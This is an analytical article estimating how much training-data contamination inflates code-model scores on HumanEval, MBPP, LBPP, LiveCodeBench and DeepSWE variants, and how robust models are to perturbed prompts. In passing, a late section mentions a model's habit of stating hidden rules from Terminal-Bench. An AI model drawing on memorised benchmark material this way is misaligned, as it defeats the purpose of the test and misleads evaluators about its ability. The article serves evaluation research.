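A model that writes out HumanEval problems from memory might have solved them without seeing them in training. To find out how many points exposure added, some researchers compare a model's results on problems that have a match in its training data with its results on the rest. Others train two versions of a model, one with benchmark problems in its data and one without.

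### Problems with and without a match

Riddell and colleagues made the most detailed comparison for HumanEval. They searched the GitHub portion of the Pile, used to train Pythia and CodeGen-NL, and 60 GB of Python from The Stack, used to train StarCoderBase. They counted a HumanEval problem as seen if any program scored 100 out of 100 for similarity to its reference solution, measured by either edit distance or program structure.

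By this rule, 31 of the 164 problems (18.9%) had a match in The Stack and 20 (12.2%) had one in the Pile. The largest StarCoderBase model, with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 64.5% of the 31 seen problems and 22.6% of the other 133. Its score on the whole benchmark was 30.5%, so leaving out the seen problems lowered it by about 8 points. Leaving out the problems with a match in the Pile lowered Pythia's score from 9.8% to 4.2% and CodeGen-NL's from 14.6% to 8.3%.

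Riddell and colleagues also recalculated the scores after removing problems with looser matches. Subtracting one result from the next gives StarCoderBase's success rate at each level of similarity.

| Best match in The Stack | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | 20 (65%) |
| Over 90, under 100 | 34 | 15 (44%) |
| Over 80, up to 90 | 39 | 3 (8%) |
| 80 or less | 60 | 12 (20%) |

StarCoderBase did far better on problems with very close matches, but it did worse on problems with a match scoring between 80 and 90 than on those with no match above 80. The latter difference may be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that a moderately close match helped.

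Even code that matches a solution perfectly may be unrelated to HumanEval. The search covered only the body of each reference solution, which is sometimes a single line such as `return x + y` or `return len(string)`. A project can contain the first just because it has a function that adds two numbers. Riddell and colleagues acknowledge that the structure comparison also produced false matches. For example, HumanEval's solution for multiplying the last digits of two numbers matched a line that checks which of two distances is smaller.

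The Pile is older than HumanEval, so none of its 20 matches can be a leaked copy. CodeGen-NL solved 12 of those 20 problems (60%) but only 8.3% of the rest. The most likely explanation is that these problems are easy and their solutions are common in ordinary code.

### A comparison model from another training set

A second model can help separate the effect of exposure from that of easier problems. Suppose StarCoderBase does better on problems with a match in The Stack. A model that never trained on The Stack should also do better on those problems if they are easier, but not if exposure is the reason.

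Riddell and colleagues could run this test properly on MBPP. Of its 500 test problems, 104 had a match in The Stack, 18 had one in the Pile, and only 2 had a match in both.

| Model | Trained on | 104 problems with a match in The Stack | Other 396 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | The Stack | 71.2% | 33.8% |
| CodeGen-NL 16B | The Pile | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The last figure follows from CodeGen-NL's overall score of 19.6%. CodeGen-NL solved a smaller share of the matched problems than of the others, so StarCoderBase is unlikely to have done well on them because they were easy. If StarCoderBase would have solved 33.8% of them without exposure, exposure added about 8 points to its MBPP score. If they were as much harder for StarCoderBase as for CodeGen-NL, exposure added about 11 points.

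The same test doesn't work on HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems with a match in the Pile also have one in The Stack. CodeGen-NL must have solved at least 8 of those 16, so it solved at least 26% of the problems matched in The Stack and at most 12% of the others. The matched problems were therefore easier even for a model that can't have seen HumanEval. The 8-point fall in StarCoderBase's score probably overstates how much those matches raised it.

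Exposure may still explain some of the fall, since The Stack contains at least one word-for-word copy of a HumanEval problem. The search covered only one solution to each problem, and only Python files, so it could also have missed exposure that helped StarCoderBase on the other 133 problems.

### Training on half of MBPP

Researchers can avoid the question of difficulty by choosing at random which problems a model sees. Spiesberger and colleagues split MBPP into random halves and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half, about 210 problems. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on chosen examples after the general training. They trained one version on exact copies of the problems and another on newly generated semantic duplicates, both with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5.

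Before this training, Olmo 3 solved 46.4% of MBPP and 55.3% of HumanEval. HumanEval served as a control because the researchers did not train the model on its problems. The table gives the scores after training, with the change in brackets.

| Fine-tuned on | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 63.0 (+16.6) | 48.8 (+2.4) | 49.2 (−6.1) |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 (+8.7) | 53.6 (+7.2) | 67.0 (+11.7) |

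With exact copies, the gap between the two halves directly measures inflation, because the unseen half is equally hard on average and the model had no special exposure to it in this training. The gap is 14 points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 24. The model learned the copied problems and very little else. Its HumanEval score fell, but the drop could easily be due to chance.

After training on semantic duplicates, by contrast, the scores on the two halves of MBPP ended up only 1.5 points apart, and the HumanEval score rose by more than the score on either half. That HumanEval gain is about twice its standard error, so the true effect could be much smaller. Still, it looks more like learning than recall, because the model improved on a different benchmark. Training on texts that resembled MBPP problems without duplicating them did not significantly raise either score.

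The control matters because comparing seen and unseen halves of a test can miss some inflation. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, its score rose by about 20 points on both halves. Its score on TrueDetective, another test built on mystery stories, stayed at about 28%. The model may have learned MuSR's format and recurring patterns rather than how to reason, which the researchers call shallow generalisation. Their evidence for this is limited, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on TrueDetective and its score might not have reflected a real improvement.

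In Python, semantic duplicates raised scores on more than one benchmark. Training on MBPP's tasks seems to have made Olmo 3 better at writing short Python functions in general. Neither benchmark can show whether this training also helps with larger programs.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic amount of exposure. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 of Olmo 3's training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and added semantic duplicates of MuSR problems at that rate to a set of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR problems than versions trained on clean data. However, duplicates of 125 problems made up 5% of the training set, which is a large share for one benchmark. The researchers didn't run this version with code.

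### Descriptions and solutions have to appear together

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the effects of data contamination in Code Intelligence*, tested four ways that training data can contain a task: only the input, only the output, both in separate places, and both together as a pair. For code generation, the input is a problem's description and the output is a program that solves it. They also had models translate code between languages and summarise it, with tasks in both Java and Python.

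The researchers began with two small models of an older type, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which they had the resources to train from scratch. They trained one version of each on data that included test problems and another on data that didn't. They then fine-tuned both versions on up to 100,000 examples of the task, for 50 passes. After that, none of the four kinds of contamination made a significant difference.

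Without the fine-tuning, contamination with pairs gave GPT-2 a clear advantage. It scored 7.2 for writing Python with contamination and 4.0 without, and 4.7 and 2.2 for Java. These are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference text on a scale of 0 to 100, so both versions wrote very poor code. An advantage also remained on most tasks after a short round of fine-tuning on 500 examples. Large-scale training on the task had apparently outweighed whatever the model had memorized.

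LLaMA 33B and StarCoder were too large to retrain, so Yang, Lin and colleagues tested them on samples from the models' own training data and on copies of those samples with functions and variables renamed. Only paired exposure made a significant difference, raising scores by 4 to 17% of their original value. For StarCoder writing Python, the BLEU score was 9.3 on the originals and 7.9 on the altered copies.

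These percentages can't be converted into HumanEval points, because BLEU measures how closely the text matches, not whether the code works. The renamed programs may also contain less natural names, which are harder for a model to reproduce whether or not it has seen the original.

The finding about pairs is more useful, and it fits a failure that Riddell and colleagues describe. One MBPP problem asks for the sum n + (n−2) + (n−4) and so on. The Stack contains at least ten matches for its solution, yet StarCoderBase wrote a loop that added up every whole number below n. The model's training data included the right code but may never have paired it with that description. This offers little reassurance about HumanEval, because a copy of the full dataset includes each description with its solution.

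### How much a model forgets

A model may also forget a problem it saw early in training. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters on web text and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They repeated some questions 4 times and others up to 144 times, and held out 10,000 for comparison.

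A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. With that much training, the largest model correctly answered 52% of the questions it had not seen, 68% of those it had seen 4 times and 95% of those it had seen 144 times. Model size also mattered. When every model read the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of a question added 5 points for the model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for the one with 1.6 billion.

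Longer training reduced the effect of exposure. In one experiment, the smallest model was trained on the questions early on, then on new text for five times the standard length. By the end, its advantage had disappeared, even on questions repeated 144 times. In a repeat of this experiment reported in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the effect of 144 copies shrank but remained statistically significant.

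Bordt and colleagues found similar forgetting in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through its training, and its scores rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone, which left about 2 points.

Models may forget HumanEval less easily than they forgot these questions. Exposure had the strongest effect when Bordt and colleagues spread it evenly over training, and copies of HumanEval are scattered across many repositories. Synthetic exercises are often added late in training, as they were for phi-1, which leaves less time for the model to forget them. The researchers infer from the training settings of Llama 3 405B, a much larger model, that it has probably forgotten the first 10% of its data. They expect real forgetting to be faster than this method implies, but they couldn't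 test it at that scale.

Picking the right option in a multiple-choice test takes less memorization than writing out a whole solution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied tests that require written solutions. They trained small models, with up to 344 million parameters, on web text plus as many as 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Ten copies or fewer made almost no difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them to near their maximum. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Longer solutions were harder for the models to recite, which matters less for HumanEval because most of its solutions are only a few lines long.

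The median HumanEval prompt has 99 copies on GitHub, but that doesn't mean a modern model has reached the point where these scores jumped. A hundred copies of MATH come to about 140 million tokens, which was 2% of the training data for the largest model and 20% for the smallest. A hundred copies of HumanEval are a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens used to train a modern model. But larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a text, so we can't simply scale the threshold up in proportion to the training data.

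Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested forgetting with Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with up to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the MBPP test problems. These versions' scores rose sharply, then fell until they nearly matched those of the clean versions.

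The researchers then trained both versions further on separate MBPP practice problems, and a gap of roughly 2 to 4 points reappeared. The contaminated models had apparently kept some of what they learned from the test problems, and practice on similar ones made it usable again. Kocyigit and Yildirim had kept HumanEval out of the added data. After fine-tuning on worked answers, the contaminated models led on MBPP but had no extra lead on HumanEval, which points to inflation. After reinforcement learning, they also led on HumanEval, though by less than on MBPP, so part of their gain was probably skill.

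A gap this small could be chance in any one model. With 500 problems and scores near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 3 points. The same effect appeared in several models and on a maths benchmark, which is stronger evidence. The finding may also be consistent with the GPT-2 results, where the effect disappeared after heavy fine-tuning. MBPP has fewer than 500 problems outside its test set, so fine-tuning on them was closer to the short round after which GPT-2 kept its advantage.

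### Practice on the same kind of task

Training on problems that resemble a test's can also raise a model's score, even if none of them duplicate the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task". They don't regard it as cheating, but they argue that it distorts comparisons, because one model may beat another only by having trained more on such problems. They propose giving every model the same training on such problems before testing it.

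Codex-S's 9-point gain on HumanEval is an early example. Olmo 3's gain of nearly 12 points on HumanEval after training on MBPP duplicates is probably another. A few tasks may appear in both benchmarks, but this overlap is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the shared tasks would have to include about 19 HumanEval problems that the model couldn't solve before.

As with Codex-S, Olmo 3's gain isn't inflation if it carries over to other short functions. Its HumanEval score could still mislead someone choosing between Olmo 3 and a model without such practice. The 12-point advantage would be real for short exercises, but it might shrink or disappear in a large software project, where practice with exercises would matter much less.

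### From nothing to 45 points

The estimates for Python differ widely because the models met the test problems in very different ways.

| Model and test | Exposure | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, MBPP | Five copies early in 25 billion tokens | Near 0, then 2 to 4 points after practice |
| StarCoderBase, HumanEval | Matching code in The Stack | 0 to 8 points |
| StarCoderBase, MBPP | Matching code in The Stack | 8 to 11 points |
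| Olmo 3, seen half of MBPP | Fine-tuning on exact copies | About 14 points |

For a model that came across HumanEval in a large, ordinary collection of code, 0 to 10 points is a reasonable estimate of the inflation. It should be near the top of that range, or above it, if the model saw descriptions and solutions together, often, and late in training. Phi-1 falls within the range, since it lost at most 5.5 points when its developers retrained it without exercises resembling HumanEval problems. CodeLlama's gain of 45 points is far above the range, but it came from training on nothing but rewritten HumanEval problems.

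These figures also come from models with a lot of room to improve. Without the added exposure, Olmo 3 failed 45% of HumanEval problems and CodeLlama failed 64%. A model that could solve nearly all of them without it has much less to gain, so the larger estimates matter mainly for small and older models, and for any new model that scores high on HumanEval but not on other tests.

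## Whether scores hold on altered and new problems

If a HumanEval score reflects ability, a model should do about as well on unseen problems of equal difficulty. Researchers have tested this with altered HumanEval problems, new problems in the same style, and problems published after a model's training cut-off. Scores usually fall, sometimes by more than 40 points. But a fall shows inflation only if the substitute problems are no harder than the originals, and in many of these tests they are harder.

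Added difficulty alone can lower scores substantially. Cognition deliberately made *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, harder than the previous version. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average, and the grading is stricter. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% on it, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, while SWE-2 scores 23.9%, down from 50.0%. Four other current models fall by amounts in between. Familiarity with the old tasks may have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain these results. The differences in how far scores fell don't point to familiarity either, because some models may do worse on larger tasks.

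### Splitting a fall into difficulty and familiarity

Suppose a model solves 90% of the original problems and 75% of a set of variants. To find out how much of the 15-point drop occurs because the variants are harder, a researcher needs a comparison group that has seen neither set, such as programmers who have never come across HumanEval or models whose training data can't have included it.

| | Originals | Variants | Fall |
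|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Comparison group without exposure | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

The model and the group each solve 75% of the variants, which are new to both. The group's 85% on the originals is therefore a good estimate of what the model would have scored there without exposure. The model scored 90%, so familiarity inflated its score by 5 points, and the other 10 points of its 15-point drop are due to the variants being harder. If the group had scored 75% on both sets, the whole drop would be inflation, and if it had also fallen from 90% to 75%, none of the drop would be.

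The calculation is less certain when the group is weaker than the model. Suppose the group solves 70% of the originals and 60% of the variants. Subtracting its 10-point fall from the model's again leaves 5 points for familiarity, but a 10-point fall may not mean the same thing at 70% as at 90%. Comparing odds gives a different estimate. The group's odds of solving a problem drop from 70:30 to 60:40, or from 2.33 to 1.5, a factor of 0.64. The model's odds on the variants are 75:25, or 3. Dividing 3 by 0.64 gives odds of about 4.7 on the originals without familiarity, or a score of 82%. The model scored 90%, so by this method familiarity added nearly 8 points. Neither method is clearly right, so a comparison group close to the model's own level is better.

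Chance adds more uncertainty. With 164 problems, one variant of each, and a correlation of 0.5 between results on a problem and its variant, the drop in the model's score has a standard error of about 3 points. Even if the comparison group is large enough to make its own error negligible, the estimate that familiarity accounts for 5 points has a 95% interval from about −1 to 11.

Suitable comparison groups are also hard to find. Models that predate HumanEval are far too weak, and hiring programmers is expensive. A developer could train a second version of a model without the benchmark, as Kocyigit and Yildirim did with small models and MBPP, but outsiders can't do this with a commercial model. Most studies that use new problems therefore report only the total fall in scores.

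### Variants of the same problem

Variants come closest to keeping difficulty fixed. In *Addressing Data Leakage in HumanEval Using Combinatorial Test Design*, Bradbury and More (2024) propose building a benchmark from templates that can each produce many concrete tasks. They choose the tasks for their alternative to HumanEval, called HumanEval_T, using combinatorial test design, a software-testing technique that covers many combinations of options with few cases.

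The function count_above, which counts the numbers in a list that are above a limit, could become a template with three blanks. Each version would return the count or the sum of the numbers that are above, below or equal to a reference value, which could be a given limit, the list's first number or its average. These options make 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 tasks, but nine well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of options from different blanks.

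Bradbury and More want tasks from the same template to be different enough that leakage has little effect, but similar enough to be interchangeable as measures of performance. These aims conflict because a model that has memorised a solution containing ">" can solve a variant by changing the ">" to "<", so its score would stay high and the inflation would go undetected. Training on rewritten HumanEval problems more than doubled CodeLlama's score on the originals, which shows that a model can reuse a solution it learned from a differently worded problem. A small fall in score on template variants is therefore weak evidence against inflation, while a large fall is better evidence for it, as long as the variants are no harder.

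Templates also provide a partial check on whether difficulty explains a gap in scores. The version that compares each number with the average needs an extra step, so it may be slightly harder than the original. But if a model does equally well on eight unpublished versions and much better on the published one, difficulty is an unlikely explanation, unless the published version is the easiest.

DyCodeEval, from 2025, keeps the underlying algorithm and uses language models to put the problem in a new setting. For example, count_above could become a question about how many sensors in a greenhouse have passed a temperature limit. This removes the familiar wording while leaving the required program almost unchanged. However, the model being tested must also find the programming task inside a longer story, which could explain part of any drop in its score.

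Siddiq and colleagues made much smaller changes, correcting HumanEval's spelling mistakes, inconsistent layout, misleading function names and wrong examples, such as one that showed an empty line where the function should return None. They gave five models the original and corrected prompts and collected 20 programs for each. Researchers test robustness by adding typos and other perturbations to prompts. These corrections do the reverse, so they should make the problems slightly easier if they have any effect.

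GPT-3.5's pass@1 in Python rose from 24.9% to 27.5%, while the score of CodeGen-2.5, an open code model, fell from 6.6% to 3.9%. These results are very weak evidence about familiarity, because the scoring seems to have been faulty. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, ChatGPT scored about three times as high and StarCoder almost ten times as high. Every model also scored zero on the seven Python problems whose function names Siddiq and colleagues had corrected, most likely because the tests still called the old names.

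Comparing the models' programs with the reference solutions is more useful. If the exact wording of a prompt had triggered a memorised solution, corrected prompts should have produced fewer copies. For GPT-3.5, the number of problems with a type 1 clone fell from 4 to 3, and the number with a type 2 clone or closer stayed at 11. The number with a clone of any type, including type 3, the loosest, rose from 32 to 42. Siddiq and colleagues say the corrected prompts produced no more clones than the originals, which isn't true when type 3 clones are included. The test can't separate recall from skill, because correcting a few typos probably changes too little to disrupt a model's memory, and a type 3 clone may just be a standard solution that the model wrote independently.

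### Harder versions of HumanEval problems

EvoEval (Xia et al., 2024) uses GPT-4 to turn HumanEval problems into new ones. Some add requirements, and others combine two problems into one. These changes make a memorised solution less useful, but they also make many of the problems harder by design.

Combining two problems into one can lower a model's score even if the model has never seen HumanEval. If a model solves 90% of ordinary problems and has to get two independent parts right, it will solve about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the combined problems, a loss of 9 points. A model that solves 60% of ordinary problems would solve about 36% of the combined ones, a loss of 24 points. The gap between the two models would grow from 30 points to 45 even if neither were familiar with the originals, so a change in the gap isn't evidence of inflation by itself.

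### LBPP and its 43-point falls

Matton and colleagues created an entirely new set of problems, LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), to avoid using HumanEval's. It has 161 problems in the same general format. The problem writers had experience of competitive programming and worked from scratch or took ideas from textbooks that weren't freely available online. Reviewers checked that the problems were original, hard and unambiguous, and about a third of the proposals failed.

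The writers also had to create problems that a strong internal model at Cohere couldn't solve. LBPP is therefore harder than HumanEval by design, and it may be especially hard for models with the same weaknesses as that internal model. It also covers different topics. Matton and colleagues found that, of the problems both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Cohere's Command R Refresh got wrong, 18% involved graph algorithms and 8% involved Pandas, a Python library for data analysis. HumanEval's problems need only Python's standard library.

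All 28 models did worse on LBPP than on HumanEval. Matton and colleagues report that leading models did up to 43% worse, meaning percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 77% to 34%, losing more than half its score. GPT-4o fell from 90% to 63%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 88% to 64%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores no longer measure what the best models can do, but they are still useful for studying how HumanEval scores relate to results on new problems.

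Added difficulty could explain most of these drops, because LBPP includes only problems that a strong model had failed. The scores can still show whether some models do unusually well on HumanEval for their level on LBPP, so the table groups models with similar LBPP scores.

| Model | LBPP | HumanEval | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 92% | 42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 82% | 33 |
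| GPT-4 | 53% | 82% | 29 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 54% | 84% | 30 |
| Codestral 22B | 40% | 82% | 42 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40% | 74% | 34 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 42% | 74% | 32 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 39% | 73% | 34 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 38% | 73% | 35 |

Mistral Large scores 8 to 10 points higher on HumanEval than three models that do about as well on LBPP. Codestral, also from Mistral, scores 8 to 9 points higher on HumanEval than its own group of models with similar LBPP scores. The other models in each group differ by only 1 or 2 points on HumanEval. A difference in difficulty between the benchmarks doesn't easily explain this pattern, since every model faced the same two sets of problems.

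The scores of Mistral Large and Codestral were therefore plausibly inflated by 8 to 10 points more than those of similar models. This estimate is rough because each score has an error of 2 to 4 points, and the two models stand out partly because they are the most extreme in a long list. They may also have been trained more on short, simple functions, which would give them real but narrow skill. Mixtral, from the same company, shows no such excess. The comparison also can't reveal inflation that all the models share, because none of them is known to be free of exposure to HumanEval.

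Although scores were much lower on LBPP than on HumanEval, Matton and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two across all the models. They published LBPP in full and expected it to leak in time, so newer models may have been trained on its problems.

### Problems published after the training cut-off

Programming contests supply new problems with known dates. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected 612 problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces contests held between May 2023 and August 2024. An evaluator can score a model only on problems that appeared after its training cut-off, or compare its results on problems from before and after that date. Multi-LCB extends the benchmark to other programming languages.

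The clearest fall was in DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model, which solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, when DeepSeek released its code models. GPT-4o's scores also fell sharply on LeetCode problems published after its training cut-off in late 2023. Codestral scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones, a much smaller drop that slightly harder problems could explain.

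A two-month window contains only about 40 LeetCode problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points. The DeepSeek model's fall from 60% to almost zero is far too large to be chance. Harder problems are also an unlikely cause, because GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large showed no significant change over the same months. On AtCoder problems, every model's results stayed fairly stable. This is strong evidence that the DeepSeek model had been trained on LeetCode problems, but it is not direct evidence about HumanEval.

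The same kind of comparison can also suggest that a model did worse on new problems because they were harder, not because it had seen the old ones. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) asks models to write test cases for LeetCode programs. OpenAI's o3-mini, which has a cut-off of October 2023, did worse on programs published after that date. But so did three models with later cut-offs, for which the October date should have made no difference. The paper attributes the lower scores to the length of the path that a test had to follow through the code, which had grown from an average of 220 statements to 289.

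### Easy contest problems and HumanEval+

Jain and colleagues also compared models' scores on HumanEval+, the version with stricter tests, with their scores on LiveCodeBench's easy contest problems from September 2023 to May 2024. The correlation was moderate, at 0.72, and the models fell into two groups. Base models and closed commercial models scored about the same on both benchmarks. Many fine-tuned open models did much better on HumanEval+.

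The most extreme example is a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, which solved 60% of HumanEval+ and 26% of the easy contest problems. It ranked above Command R+, a Cohere model nearly 100 times its size, on HumanEval+ but far below it on the contest problems. A larger DeepSeek model and CodeQwen both beat Claude 3 Sonnet on HumanEval+ and trailed it by more than 20 points on the contest problems.

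A model in the first group that solved 26% of the contest problems should solve about 26% of HumanEval+. The small DeepSeek model scored 34 points higher. Tuning to the benchmark and semantic duplicates in the fine-tuning data could explain much of this gap. But some of it may be real skill at short exercises, which were common in fine-tuning data at the time.

The prompts also differed. Base models saw a solved example before each contest problem and fine-tuned models did not, so the two groups aren't perfectly comparable. Fine-tuning did bring some general improvement. It raised the LiveCodeBench scores of three larger open models by 7 to 10 points, which would not have happened if it had only taught them HumanEval.

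The equal scores of the closed models are weaker evidence that their HumanEval results were accurate. Jain and colleagues set the difficulty levels of the contest problems partly by looking at HumanEval scores, so a rough match between the two tests is to be expected. The closed models had also been exposed to HumanEval, since OpenAI found pieces of a quarter of its problems in GPT-4's training data. If their HumanEval scores were inflated by 5 points and the contest problems were slightly easier than HumanEval's, the two scores could still match. The comparison is good evidence that many fine-tuned open models of 2023 and 2024 had more inflated scores than other models, but it can't measure how inflated the other models' scores were.

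### MaxxBench and current coding agents

Researchers now use variants to test agents that work on whole software projects. DeepSWE, a benchmark from the startup Datacurve, has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the tasks are written from scratch and their solutions are never added to the public projects. This makes it harder for a model to get the solutions from GitHub.

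In October 2026, Lo and Lo published MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. Some changes are as small as requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun in which two recent models attempted each original task four times and each modified task twice.

| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Fall (points) | Share of score kept |
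|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 82% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 81% |

With 89 tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between each task and its variant, these falls have a standard error of no more than about 5 points, so chance is a poor explanation. Each model still solved nearly two thirds or more of the modified tasks and kept about four fifths of its original score. A model that could only repeat stored solutions would have done much worse on tasks where the old solution fails the new tests. However, a model could adapt a memorised solution to a small change such as lowercase filenames, so memorisation may still account for some of the remaining score.

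The lost points are just as hard to interpret. The researchers who reran MaxxBench see them as a sign that models may be overfitted to particular benchmarks. But a model that had never seen DeepSWE would show the same fall if it overlooked a new requirement in about one of every five or six tasks it could otherwise solve. The fall is due to familiarity if a model overlooked the requirement because it expected the familiar version of the task, and to difficulty if the change just gave it one more thing to get wrong.

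The new tests may also be stricter than the old ones, which can lower scores considerably. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified but left the tasks unchanged. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had passed the old ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. That fall of 16.6 points is slightly larger than either fall on MaxxBench, even though the agents were as familiar with the tasks as before.

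Neither model in the MaxxBench rerun can serve as a control for the other, because both are recent enough to have been tuned to DeepSWE. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell by 2.5 points more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a difference well within chance. Kimi's habit of stating hidden rules from Terminal-Bench is therefore no reason to think it had more exposure to DeepSWE than the other model.

An earlier model would make a better comparison. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 led the first published results, in May 2026, with 70%. Datacurve tested that model before making the tasks public, so GPT-5.5 is unlikely to have trained on them. Researchers could run the same version on the 89 original tasks and their variants. If it also lost around 15 points, harder tasks or stricter tests would be enough to explain the newer models' falls in score. If it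 lost only 2 or 3, familiarity with the original tasks would be a much more likely cause.

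## Whether familiarity makes Python look more stable than other languages

A typo in a prompt can make a model fail a problem it would otherwise solve. If models have memorised HumanEval's Python problems, they may recognise a problem despite the typo, and Python would then look more stable than Java or C++ for reasons unrelated to the languages. But a typo could also stop a model from recognising a problem it had memorised, which would make Python look less stable.

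The usual measure of stability is the robust drop, the share of its original score that a model loses when the prompts change slightly:

robust drop = (original score − score on perturbed prompts) / original score

A model that falls from 60% to 42% loses 18 of its 60 points, a robust drop of 30%. The same 18-point loss from a score of 90% is a robust drop of only 20%.

### ReCode's results for Python

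Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) perturbed the prompts of HumanEval and MBPP in *ReCode*. They changed the descriptions in ten ways, such as adding typos, capitalizing random letters, substituting synonyms and translating the text into German and back. They also changed function names, code and layout in six ways each. Changes to code and layout require existing code, so for these they added the first half of the reference solution to the prompt.

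One HumanEval problem asks for the decimal part of a number. After typos turned "smaller" into "wnaller" and "part" into "pert", the largest CodeGen model added the decimal part back to the whole part and returned the original number. For 90% of a sample of the altered prompts, a majority of five annotators judged that the meaning was exactly the same. Some of the remaining prompts may have posed a slightly different task, which would make the models look less robust than they are.

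For each random change, Wang and colleagues made five versions of the prompt, and the model had to solve all five. To count as robust to a group of changes, it had to solve every version of every change in the group. The table gives the results for the largest CodeGen model, which had extra training in Python.

| What changed | Original score | Perturbed score | Robust drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 30.5% | 12.8% | 58% |
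| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 30% |
| Code | 54.9% | 15.9% | 71% |
| Layout | 54.9% | 35.4% | 36% |

Individually, the ten description changes lower this model's score by 24% on average, less than half the 58% drop in the table. It is therefore hard to interpret a robust drop without knowing the rule used to calculate it.

On average, the nine models in the study were more stable on HumanEval than on MBPP. Changes to descriptions lowered their scores by 61% on HumanEval and 75% on MBPP. Familiarity with HumanEval doesn't seem to explain the difference, because GPT-J shows the same pattern (70% and 90%) and came out in June 2021, before OpenAI published HumanEval. Wang and colleagues point instead to the more varied coding style in MBPP.

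All nine models are old and weak, and none solved more than 31% of HumanEval problems when given the original prompts. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) still reports this evaluation on the same three model families.

### The extension to Java, C++ and JavaScript

Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, applied the same kinds of change to the Java, C++ and JavaScript versions of HumanEval. They translated the stricter tests of HumanEval+ into each language and tested six models: two sizes each of InCoder and CodeGen, and the newer Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder. They didn't rerun Python, because ReCode had already tested it.

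They conclude that Java is the most robust of the three languages and C++ the most fragile. The ranking is less clear when their results are averaged over the six models.

| What changed | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 62% | 49% | 55% |
| Function name | 54% | 40% | 37% |
| Code | 38% | 57% | 40% |
| Layout | 30% | 42% | 26% |

Java has the largest drop of the three languages when the description or function name changes, while C++ does worst only on changes to code and layout. Rabbi and colleagues also write that Java has the largest drops in the stronger models.

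The order of the languages also changes from model to model. When the code changed, the smaller InCoder lost 80% of its score in C++ and 31% in Java, while Magicoder lost 26% in C++ and 34% in Java. Some of these figures are based on very few problems. The smaller InCoder solved only about four of the 164 Java problems, so each failure added about 25 points to its robust drop.

The C++ results for code and layout may also reflect a technical fault. Adding half of the solution to the prompt raised the smaller CodeGen's score from 14% to 56% in Java, but only from 12% to 13% in C++. Half a correct solution should help in any language, so there may have been a fault in the C++ prompts or in how the evaluators assembled the programs. The Java results are also odd, because both CodeGen models lost at least 94% of their score when one line of code was split in two, while the larger InCoder lost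 only 12%.

### Setting Python beside the other languages

Four models appear in both studies. The table gives each model's average robust drop across the ten description changes, measured with HumanEval's original tests or translations of them.

| Model | Python | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder 1B | 24% | 90% | 57% | 63% |
| InCoder 6B | 26% | 68% | 49% | 58% |
| CodeGen 2B | 23% | 45% | 43% | 59% |
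| CodeGen 6B | 28% | 68% | 44% | 65% |

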